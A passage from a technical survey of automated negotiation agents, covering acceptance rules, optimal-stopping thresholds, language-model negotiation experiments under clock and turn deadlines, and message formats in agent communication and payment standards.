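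With this encoding, the network can't tell apart two offers that are worth the same to its agent. If Ben offered Ana her favourite film at his favourite time, she could learn a lot about what he wants, but the network would receive only 0.7, the same value as for the compromise film at her favourite time. When the program converts a value back into an offer, it can't tell which of two equally valued bundles Ben prefers, so it may propose the one he likes less.

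Sengupta and colleagues trained a separate strategy against each of several known agents. A second network takes the opponent's recent offers as input, again expressed as their utility to the agent, and estimates which known agent the opponent most resembles. The agent can then switch or combine strategies during a negotiation. Adding the agent's own offers to the second network's input made little difference to its accuracy.

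Bagga and colleagues summarised all the offers received instead of keeping only the last few. Their agent uses the utility of the latest offer, the best so far, the average and the variability, along with the time and scenario details such as the discount factor. This summary keeps some trace of the early offers but loses their order. Offers worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 look the same to the agent as offers worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, though the first opponent has just become less generous and the second more generous. The agent did better than earlier competition agents on both its own utility and the two sides' joint results.

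Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contents of the offers. They represent the scenario as a graph, with a node for each issue, a node for each possible choice and one node for the negotiation as a whole. Each choice carries five numbers:

- its weight in the agent's own utility
- whether the opponent's last offer included it
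- whether the agent's own last offer included it
- the share of the opponent's offers that have included it
- the share of the agent's own offers that have included it

Each issue has two numbers, its weight and how many choices it has, and the last node holds the number of issues and the share of time used. The friends' film outing has 11 choices and 3 issues, so the network would receive 63 numbers. Adding a fourth issue with four places to eat would quadruple the number of possible offers but raise the input only to 85 numbers. A graph network applies the same calculation to every node, so it can handle scenarios of different sizes.

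The shares are informative because people and programs tend to keep asking for what matters most to them. If nine of Ben's ten offers include the same time slot, he probably values it. But the shares don't record when he made those offers, so they can't show the network that he insisted on the slot at first and dropped it later. Renting and colleagues acknowledged that a network given the full sequence of offers might have done better, but they used the summary to keep the computation manageable.

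Renting and colleagues trained the agent for two million steps, with a limit of 40 rounds and randomly generated scenarios of 200 to 1,000 possible offers. Its opponents were three clock-based agents (Boulware, linear and Conceder) and one that made random offers and accepted anything worth more than 0.6. They then tested it in 1,000 negotiations against each opponent, on scenarios it had never seen, and it performed well against all four. On a single fixed scenario, it did about as well as an earlier method that can handle only one scenario. When they added the agents from the 2022 ANAC competition to both training and testing, it performed much worse.

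The four simple opponents are an easy test. The offers of three of them depend only on time, so the share of time used and their last offer are enough to predict most of what they will do next. Competition agents respond to the offers they receive, so the order of past moves matters more, and the summary leaves out that order. The drop may not come from the encoding, since the stronger agents are also harder to beat with any encoding.

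### Earlier talks with the same opponent

An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly can also use the history of previous negotiations. In *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022) built an agent with four strategies and a selector that picks one before the negotiation begins. The selector uses features of the scenario and eight numbers that describe how the opponent behaved in earlier negotiations. A program tuned the strategies one at a time, choosing each to add as much as possible to the existing ones.

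In a tournament modelled on ANAC, with a deadline of 60 seconds, this agent scored 5.6 percent more than the runner-up. On new test cases, always using the strategy that had done best in training gave an average utility of 0.742, whereas a perfect selector would have reached 0.840 with the same four strategies. No strategy was best in every case, and the one that had done best in training was the sole best choice in only 28 percent of the test cases.

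An agent can use such a record only if it knows who its opponent is and is allowed to keep notes, which the 2026 ANAC contest forbids.

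## When an agent accepts

Once a strategy from the previous section has produced an agent's next proposal, the agent must decide whether to send it or accept the offer it has just received. Accepting ends the negotiation, so the agent gives up any better offer that might have followed. Countering rejects the current offer, and there may be no time for another. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) call this the acceptance dilemma in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*.

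### Comparing an offer with the agent's own proposals

Most programs use a simple test. Researchers label these tests AC, for "acceptance condition".

| Rule | The agent accepts an offer worth at least as much to it as |
|---|---|
| ACnext | the offer it would otherwise propose next |
| ACprev | the last offer it proposed |
| ACasp | its current aspiration level |
| AClow | the worst offer it has proposed so far or is about to propose |
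| ACconst | a fixed number, such as 0.8 |

A sixth rule, ACtime, has the agent accept any offer at all once a set time has passed.

The most common rule among the agents that Baarslag and colleagues surveyed was ACnext, under which an agent accepts any offer at least as good for it as its own next proposal. If an agent is about to propose a deal worth 0.60 to itself and the other side offers one worth 0.65, countering would risk a refusal in order to get a worse deal. But an offer worth less than the agent's next proposal can still be worth accepting.

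An example adapted from De Jonge's textbook shows how ACnext goes wrong. An agent's aspiration level is 0.70, and on each turn it proposes an offer worth between 0.70 and 0.75 to itself, hoping to find one the other side likes. Its first two proposals were worth 0.70 and 0.74, and its next would be worth 0.72. The other side now offers a deal worth 0.71. Under ACnext the agent refuses because 0.71 is less than 0.72, although its first proposal would have bound it to a deal worth 0.70 if accepted. ACprev leads to the same mistake, because 0.71 is less than 0.74. Under ACasp the agent accepts because 0.71 is above its aspiration level, and under AClow it accepts because 0.71 is better than the 0.70 it once proposed.

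The mistake would be larger for an agent that repeats old proposals, as MiCRO does when it has made more new offers than its opponent. If such an agent used ACnext and happened to choose its favourite offer to repeat, it would reject every other offer on that turn.

ACasp and AClow can also disagree. Suppose the aspiration level has fallen to 0.68, but the agent has never proposed anything worth less than 0.70 and is about to propose 0.72. It would accept 0.69 under ACasp and refuse it under AClow. If the agent has raised its demands, AClow is the more lenient rule. For example, a seller who asked for $9,500 may want $10,000 after hearing from a more eager customer, but would still accept $9,500 under AClow.

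Programmers often loosen ACnext by having the agent multiply the utility of the offer it has received by α, add β, and accept if the result is at least the utility of its next proposal. With α = 1.02 and β = 0, the offer worth 0.71 counts as 0.724, so the agent accepts it. With α = 1 and β = 0.04, the agent would also accept an offer worth 0.68, which is less than it is willing to propose. Many agents combine several rules. IAMhaggler, which competed in ANAC 2010, accepted an offer if it was worth at least 0.88, or if 1.02 times the offer's utility was at least the utility of the agent's last or next proposal.

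### Why an agent should accept less than it would propose

Near the deadline, an acceptance is safer than a proposal of equal value, because an acceptance makes a deal as long as it arrives in time. A proposal must also win the other side's agreement, and their reply must arrive before the deadline.

Suppose, as before, that each message is equally likely to take any time between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds. An agent can accept the current offer or counter with an offer worth 0.70 to itself. Assume that the other side would accept the counter-offer immediately and that failing to agree is worth nothing.

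| Seconds left | Chance that an acceptance arrives | Chance that a counter-offer and its acceptance both arrive | Lowest offer worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 92% | 0.64 |
| 1.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 80% | 18% | 0.16 |

With 1.4 seconds left, countering has a 50% chance of earning the agent 0.70 and otherwise earns nothing. That averages 0.35, so the agent should accept any offer above 0.35. A reservation value, which the agent receives if there is no agreement, raises this threshold. With a reservation value of 0.3, countering would earn 0.5 on average, so 0.5 would be the lowest offer worth accepting.

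The table covers the case where the other side is certain to agree. If the other side is equally likely to agree or refuse, and there is no time for a further exchange, the figures in the last column halve. Even with 2.4 seconds left, the agent should then accept an offer worth 0.35, although it would itself propose one worth 0.70.

A round limit has the same effect. On the last move of History A, the buyer should have accepted even $10,900, but proposing $10,900 on move 2 would have been foolish because the seller might have settled for much less. An agent should therefore base its proposals on what the other side might agree to, and its acceptances on what it can still expect if it refuses. ACnext, ACasp and AClow don't account for this difference unless the agent's own demands fall fast enough as the deadline approaches.

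### Testing the rules

Baarslag and colleagues tested acceptance rules separately from the strategies that choose proposals. They replaced the acceptance rules of three strong entrants from the 2010 competition (Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler) and tested 102 versions of the rules, counting each choice of α, β or time as a version. The opponents were all seven entrants from 2010, with their acceptance rules removed so that they could make proposals but never accept one.

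The agents negotiated on the Genius platform with a three-minute deadline and no discounting. The four scenarios were a laptop purchase (27 possible offers), a contract for bicycle parts (180), an agreement on tobacco control (576) and a shared grocery list (1,600). Each agent played both sides of each scenario against each opponent 15 times, which gave 2,520 negotiations per version. Failing to agree gave a utility of zero, so an agent's average utility was its agreement rate multiplied by the average utility of its agreements.

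| Rule | Average utility | Agreement rate | Average utility of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACconst, 0.90 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |
| ACconst, 0.55 | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| ACtime, after 95% of the time | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| ACprev | 0.680 | 80% | 0.851 |
| ACnext | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| ACnext with α = 1.02, β = 0.04 | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
| Combined rule, from 98% of the time | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

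Agents with a fixed threshold of 0.90 rarely reached a deal, but the deals they did reach were excellent. The best fixed threshold overall was 0.55, though the best value for each scenario ranged from about 0.6 for the bicycle parts to between 0.7 and 0.8 for the groceries. ACtime always produced a deal, usually a mediocre one. With ACnext, about one negotiation in five failed because neither side's demands had fallen far enough by the deadline.

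Under the winning rule, the agent uses ACnext alone until 98 percent of the time has passed. After that, it also accepts any offer at least as good as the best one it received in the most recent period, whose length equals the time remaining. The rule assumes that the next few seconds will resemble the last few. At the 98 percent mark of a three-minute negotiation, 3.6 seconds remain, so the agent looks at the offers from the previous 3.6 seconds. With one second left, it looks at the previous second. Eventually only the latest offer falls within the period, and the agent accepts it whatever it is worth, which explains why agents using the rule almost always reached a deal.

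Comparing the offer with the average of the recent offers, instead of the best of them, gave a slightly lower score of 0.754. Comparing it with the best offer of the entire negotiation lowered the score to 0.737 and the agreement rate to 93 percent, because an opponent may never repeat a generous early offer.

Baarslag and colleagues put the combined rule's advantage over plain ACnext at 12 percent or more. Its advantage over the best adjusted version in the table is about 3 percent, and the agents' original rules also scored 0.737. The setup probably exaggerates the weakness of ACnext. The opponents could not accept, so every deal depended on the rule under test, whereas a real opponent might have accepted one of the agent's own proposals. The combined rule also needs another condition when an agent has a positive reservation value. Otherwise the seller of the car could accept $5,000 in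 the last second while a dealer is waiting to pay $7,000.

Renting's doctoral thesis, *Learning in automated negotiation* (2025), used the combined rule in an agent whose settings a program tuned automatically. The training set paired 20 opponents with 56 scenarios, under a 60-second deadline. The program tried different settings, dropped poor ones early and used the results to predict which to try next. Six tuned versions began the final phase after 90 to 94 percent of the time, much earlier than the 98 percent in the original test. In seconds, however, the difference is small. The tuned agents began the phase 3.4 to 5.9 seconds before the end, and the original winner began it 3.6 seconds before. Copying the 98 percent figure into a 60-second negotiation would have left the agent only 1.2 seconds for the final phase.

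Five of the six versions compared the latest offer with the average of recent offers, and the sixth compared it with the best. All six barely lowered their demands until the final second, so they depended on this rule, or on the opponent giving in, to reach a deal. A tuned agent won a tournament modelled on ANAC by 5.1 percent. The tuning also changed how the agent made proposals, so the win cannot be attributed to the acceptance rule alone.

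### Accepting as a problem of when to stop

*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* calls rules "myopic" if they consider only the opponent's latest offer. An agent can instead estimate what the opponent will offer later and accept when waiting is no longer worthwhile. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which somebody sees offers one at a time and must decide when to take one.

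In their simplest model, the other side's offers are random. This is more plausible than it sounds when the offers are bundles, because Ben's offers can rise and fall in value to Ana even while he steadily lowers his demands. In the 2011 ANAC competition, only a quarter of the moves were better for the receiver than the previous offer.

To illustrate the calculation with the car sale, suppose each of the seller's prices is equally likely to fall anywhere between $7,000 and $11,000, whatever the buyer does. Real sellers are less erratic than this. The buyer's gain is a share of the largest possible gain, $4,000, and failing to reach a deal is worth zero.

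1. If no more offers will come, the buyer should accept any price below $11,000.
2. If one more offer will come, it will be worth 0.5 on average. The buyer should accept the current offer if it is worth at least 0.5, which means a price of $9,000 or less.
3. If two more offers will come, the first of them has an even chance of being worth at least 0.5. The buyer would then accept it, for an average of 0.75. Otherwise the buyer would refuse it and get 0.5 on average from the last one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the buyer should accept a price of $8,500 or less now.

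Each further step follows the same pattern. If v(j) is the average result of refusing when j more offers will come, then v(0) = 0 and

v(j) = 1/2 + v(j − 1)² / 2.

The threshold is about 0.86 when ten offers remain and 0.98 when a hundred remain. Like the solution for bargaining with a round limit, this calculation works backwards from the end, but it treats the other side as a source of random offers instead of a player with its own goals.

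A buyer that must use the same threshold for both remaining offers does best with 1/3, which gives 0.593 on average, compared with 0.625 for separate thresholds. A threshold of 1/3 is too low for the first offer and too high for the last. With a hundred offers to come, a fixed threshold of 0.948 gives 0.969 on average, close to the optimal 0.981, so adjusting the threshold matters most when few offers remain.

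Discounting and reservation values change the thresholds. The other side's next offer comes two rounds later, so it keeps 81 percent of its value if δ is 0.9. The thresholds with one and two offers to come then fall from 0.5 and 0.625 to about 0.41 and 0.47. Without discounting, a reservation value of 0.3 raises them from 0.5 and 0.625 to about 0.55 and 0.65.

Baarslag and Hindriks tested the method in a pie-dividing game against an opponent that made random offers. The method won an average of 86 percent of the pie with 10 rounds and 98 percent with 100, as the formula predicts, and did better than every agent from the 2010 and 2011 competitions. No rule could have done better in those conditions, so the test mainly confirms that the competition agents used worse ones.

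The method is harder to apply when the other side lowers its demands over time, because the agent must predict the range of future offers. Baarslag and Hindriks used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error. When the agent used these predictions directly, it overestimated what it could get and held out for too much. It did better with a cruder assumption, that each future offer was equally likely to be worth anything from zero to a predicted maximum. In six scenarios against opponents whose concessions depended on time, this version scored highest among the agents that had to predict their opponents' offers. The differences were small, partly because the opponents never fully conceded, and the simple Boulware agent also did surprisingly well.

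None of these opponents reacted to the offers they received. In an ordinary negotiation, a refusal and its counter-offer affect what the other side proposes next, and the model leaves this out. It also assumes that a refused offer is lost, whereas an agent can sometimes recover one by proposing it again. If the buyer could always return to the better of the last two prices, refusing with two offers to come would be worth 0.667 instead of 0.625. Under a clock deadline, the agent must also estimate how many more offers will come, for instance by dividing the time left by the usual time per exchange.

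### Recent agents and a freight market

Some strong agents still use plain ACnext. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent that came second in the 2022 ANAC league with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. It accepts an offer if the offer is better for it than the proposal it would make next. Its result does not contradict the earlier experiments, because the other agents in the league could also accept offers. In a later test by another team, it came tenth with 0.62.

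*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compares nine programs in a simulated freight market. Every shipper bargained with every carrier over a price, with up to 12 moves per pair. A matching procedure then chose which agreed deals went ahead, leaving each shipper and carrier with at most one. Most of the programs differed in many ways, but two of them, ML and ML2, used the same trained model to choose their proposals and differed only in when they accepted.

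ML accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as ML estimates it would get by continuing to negotiate. To get the estimate, it averages the values of the current offer and its own last proposal, then multiplies by the square root of the fraction of its turns remaining. (A further factor reflects how its other negotiations are going.) Suppose the offer is worth 0.3, the last proposal was worth 0.8 and half the turns remain. The estimate is 0.55 × 0.71, or about 0.39, so ML refuses.

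The team first tried using the next proposal in place of the last one, but the agent accepted far too early. If the next proposal were worth 0.5, the formula's estimate would drop to about 0.28. The agent would then accept an offer worth 0.3, which an agent using ACnext would refuse because it was about to ask for 0.5.

ML2 instead uses a separately trained classifier to estimate the probability that accepting is the right move, and accepts if the probability is at least 50 percent. The table shows how the two did as carriers. The margin is the agreed price minus the route's reference price, and counts as zero for a carrier without a match.

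| Market | ML: matched | ML: average margin | ML2: matched | ML2: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89% | $46.40 | 79% | $98.50 |
| Carriers scarce | 94% | $61.40 | 84% | $111.90 |
| Shippers scarce | 86% | $59.90 | 62% | $65.10 |

In the balanced market, ML2 made fewer deals than ML but earned about $125 on each, compared with ML's $52. When shippers were scarce, ML2 lost so many matches that its advantage almost disappeared. As shippers, the two programs earned similar profits. ML2 earned slightly less than ML in two of the markets and 12 percent more when shippers were scarce, but the margins of error overlapped in all three.

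## Language models under turn limits and clocks

The acceptance rules in the previous section take the time left as an input. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model observes these tokens but not the time that passes while it produces them. A bargaining model can count the moves so far from the conversation, but it can't tell how many seconds have passed unless the text includes the time or it can call a clock.

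### A deadline stated once

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) is the most direct test. Two copies of the same model, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate, negotiated seven issues in a job offer, including salary, start date and vacation. Each had a private table of points. The earliest start date gave the manager 4,000 more points than the latest, and the candidate 1,200 fewer. Ten vacation days had the same effect with the roles swapped, so both sides could gain by trading one issue for the other. Either side could also leave for an alternative worth 4,500 points.

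On each turn, a model wrote a message and a proposal. The other model could accept the latest proposal, make a new one or leave. Each negotiation had a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The clock counted the models' computing time plus a simulated speaking time at 150 words per minute, so a typical message of 93 words used 37 seconds of speaking time. The prompts explained this rule. They stated the limit once, at the start, and in one of the two conditions each incoming message also began with the number of seconds left. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each limit in each condition.

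The table shows how often two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal.

| Time limit | Limit stated once | Seconds left shown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| Average | 4% | 32% |

The countdown hardly changed the proposals. In both conditions, the first proposal was worth about 20,100 of a possible 23,800 points to the two sides together. But for the same time limit and the same value to the receiver, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown. Most of the failures lost points for the two sides together, since the last proposal was worth about 19,500 points to them on average and their alternatives only 9,000.

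With a limit on turns instead of time, the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations at every limit from five to nine messages. In all five failed negotiations, one side deliberately left. The pairs that knew only the time limit had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they had enough turns to agree. The comparison is not exact, because a turn limit also removes the penalty for writing long messages.

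The simulated speaking time does not explain the result either. When it was removed, the countdown raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 1 to 84 percent at a 30-second limit and from 83 to 96 percent at 60 seconds. At two minutes or more, nearly every pair agreed with or without the countdown. In a second, harder scenario, at most 5 percent of negotiations ended in a deal with the countdown and none did without it, too few to conclude much.

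### Countdowns, reminders and the model's own estimate

Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a short sentence on every turn, warning that the deadline was approaching and telling the model to act with urgency. This produced even more deals than the countdown, although it didn't state how much time was left. The warning appeared from the first turn, when the deadline was still minutes away, so it may simply have made both models less demanding. An agent that reacted this way against a firm opponent would probably get a poor deal, as a Conceder does against a Boulware agent.

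Two further conditions tested whether the models had forgotten the deadline or had not tried to track it. In the first, each turn repeated the original limit but not the time left. In the second, the prompt told the model to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The researchers ran these tests in May 2026, months after the main experiment, with new baselines for each.

| Model | Added to the prompt | Limit stated once | With the addition | Seconds left shown |
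|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Reminder of the limit | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Reminder of the limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reminder of the limit | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate of the time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate of the time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate of the time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

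Forgetting the deadline explains little, because the reminder helped two of the models only slightly and the third not at all. Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, which suggests that this model could track time roughly but did not do so unprompted. Estimating the time did not help GPT-5-mini. Without the simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in 95 to 98 percent of negotiations when the prompt stated the limit once, but in only 21 to 60 percent when it also had to estimate the time. Its estimates may have been wrong, or producing them may have used up too much time.

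### Differences between models

The main experiment covered ten configurations of models from 2025. The table averages over the three time limits.

| Model | Limit stated once | Seconds left shown | Messages per negotiation, limit stated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
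| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0% | 0% | 2.9 |

Only five of the ten differences are statistically significant. Many of the low figures are weak evidence about a model's sense of time, because the pairs had time for only two or three messages. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on wrote about 1,800 and 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's messages averaged 208 words, or 83 seconds of speaking time, so a pair could not finish three of them in 240 seconds. This explains at least part of the model's result more simply than Sehgal and colleagues' suspicion that it was a weak negotiator in this task.

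Slow models cause the same difficulty in games with people. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a bargaining game with 60-second turns, in which a language model advised human players or played for them. The designers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered in about 11 seconds on average, over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did slightly better in simulations but took more than 40 seconds.

Sehgal and colleagues had no human participants, so their results do not show whether people who heard the limit once and had no clock would do better. They also did not test many prompt wordings.

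Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested whether agents with access to a clock could work on a task for a requested length of time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable less than twice as long.

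These tests did not involve negotiation, and an agent that stops work too early on a coding task may still negotiate well. But even Astra's small errors would matter at a strict deadline, because an acceptance that arrives 5 percent late is void, and Astra finished more than 5 percent late in 34 percent of its runs. A program that relays the messages can avoid much of this risk by adding the time left to each message, as the countdown condition did.

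### Bargaining by numbers alone

Models bargain differently from people for reasons other than time pressure. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people in the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The two sides exchanged only prices. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

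| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's share of the $10,000 gain | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,000 | 70% | 5.6 |
| GPT-o4-mini | $226,000 | 90% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 4.9 |

People usually agreed on a price in the middle, while the models took about as many turns and agreed at or near the seller's minimum. Adding free text barely changed the prices. Any price between the two limits can be an equilibrium outcome in a game like this, so the models' prices are not irrational in themselves, but they are bad for the seller.

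The prompts may explain some of the gap. The buyer prompts printed in the paper come from a follow-up experiment and give the buyer a target price of $225,000. If the main experiment's prompts did the same, the model buyers may just have followed their instructions.

In the follow-up, the prompts described one side as strong or weak, for example as a seller in no hurry or one who had to sell in a recession. The two sides could write freely and had details of the house. With GPT-o4-mini, the median price was $226,300 for the strong seller and $235,000 for the weak one, the opposite of what one would expect. With each of the other three models, the median was the same for both sellers.

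### Patience in the prompt

Larger and newer models come closer to the theory when they are told how much each round of delay reduces payoffs. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The prompts gave the payoff formulas and the discount factors but no advice on what to offer.

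The models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. A round is an offer and the reply to it. The delay cost 21 to 34 percent of the largest total profit the two sides could have made, depending on the discount factors. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but found better contracts. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. A program could prevent these losses by comparing each offer with the agent's reservation value before sending an acceptance.

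The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the explained differences in how the two sides divided the profit. Patience matters this much in Rubinstein's theory too, and according to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), data on more than 25 million eBay Best Offer negotiations show that more patient buyers got lower prices. A language model's patience, however, can be set in its prompt. A firm that loses 10 percent of its gain with every round can tell its agent that it loses only 2 percent, and the agent will bargain accordingly. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

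Some designers use ordinary code to calculate the offers. The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) uses backward induction when it knows the round limit. When it doesn't, it uses Rubinstein's formula and multiplies both discount factors by 0.97 to allow for the chance that the talks end after any round. If both factors are 0.9, this raises the opener's share only from 0.526 to 0.534. Because people often refuse small shares, the agent offers them at least 37 percent of the money, compared with at least 26 percent for other programs. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a solver chooses the numbers and a language model writes the accompanying messages.

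### The protocol as a message format

Code can also check that a model follows the rules. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao write the alternating-offers protocol as a message format for Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents. There are three kinds of message:

- An offer contains the turn number, the share of each issue that the sender wants and the last turn on which the agents may agree.
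- An acceptance contains the turn number and a reference to the offer it accepts.
- A rejection ends the talks and gives a reason.

A program between the two agents checks each message before delivering it. It returns rule-breaking messages to the sender with an explanation. If a message is only suspicious, the program adds a note and delivers it.

The listed rules are weaker than the six conditions for a legal history. An acceptance must name an offer, but no rule requires that offer to be the latest. In history B, the buyer could name the earlier $9,500 offer and the message would pass. The paper's sample test program applies the latest-offer rule, since it takes the agreed split from the message just before the acceptance. To match it, the format needs one more rule requiring the acceptance to refer to the message directly before it, and the other agent to have sent that message.

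Another rule is too strict because, read literally, it prevents an agent from ever asking for more than the other has just offered it. For each issue, the shares that the two agents claim in their latest proposals may not add up to more than the whole, so if one agent asks for 70 percent, the other may ask for at most the remaining 30 percent.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the format on two issues of 100 units each. One agent valued the first issue at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the reverse. Giving each agent its preferred issue yields 400 points in total, while splitting both issues evenly yields 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two small models.

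| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average share of the maximum, when agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

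With the format, every negotiation ended in agreement. The checks did not clearly improve the average result for either model. They made the smaller model's results much more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is too small to distinguish from chance with 30 runs. The smaller model stayed close to an even split throughout and did not reach the better trade even when its messages were correct.

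The 90 percent figure is also too low. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed negotiations and found that two had ended in agreement, but the scoring program had not recognised the wording. In the third, a model proposed a 62/38 split and added the word "ACCEPT" to its own proposal, which breaks the alternation rule, as in history D. The model could make this mistake because a free-text message can contain both a proposal and an acceptance. Separate message types would have forced it to choose one.

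*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for trade between AI agents, comes closer to the latest-offer rule. Its acceptance includes a hash of the most recent offer or counter-offer. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. In history B the two codes would differ, so the seller's program could detect the mistake.

### What the agent standards specify

A2A does not define an offer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises four objects: a task, a message, an artifact (the result of a task) and a card that describes an agent. The task states in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* include "submitted", "working", "completed" and "rejected". They describe the progress of a whole task, so they can't show which of several prices is still open. Developers can add their own message types, but the four official example extensions listed in *Governance Gaps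 in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) include one for timestamps and none for bargaining. The paper also describes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which has messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering.

Payment standards define acceptance more precisely. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant sends the buyer's agent a signed checkout, which AP2 elsewhere describes as a formal version of the merchant's offer. The agent replies with a mandate, a signed authorisation that includes a hash of that checkout. Before completing the sale, the merchant must compare the hash with the checkout it sent. *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a related shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), requires the mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature.

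This procedure covers only the end of a negotiation, when the buyer's agent approves or declines the merchant's checkout. AP2 leaves any earlier haggling to other protocols. Its expiry rules apply to the buyer's permission, not to the merchant's price. A user who won't be present can sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions for the purchase, and AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not present a second such mandate until it has a receipt showing that the merchant rejected the first, because it could otherwise use one permission to buy several things. An earlier message format, AP2's *A2A Extension*, includes an example request for red shoes that expires at a stated minute.

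Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, argue that current standards leave a gap between bargaining and commitment. One agent may have valid permission to buy, and another may have checked the terms, without any record that the permission and the check apply to the version the buyer accepted. Their example is an airline that needs rooms in three hotels for stranded passengers. They propose a sequence of offer, acceptance and confirmation, in which each record cites the exact content of the one before it. The airline's software reserves the money before it accepts. The hotel then makes one final decision on that version of the offer, either confirming the booking and allocating the rooms or closing the offer.

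The hotel's clock determines whether the deadline has passed, but the airline can't treat silence after the deadline as a refusal, because a confirmation may still be on its way. It therefore keeps the money reserved until it receives a confirmation or a closure. Suppose the airline has $50,000 and accepts rooms for $30,000 from one hotel. It can't accept a $25,000 offer from another while it waits for the first hotel's answer, even if the connection fails for hours. This keeps the airline from buying more than it can afford, but it may lose the second offer. A revised offer doesn't cancel an acceptance already in transit. Eberhardt and Habiba have built the part that carries the conversations but not the software that would reserve the money and rooms.

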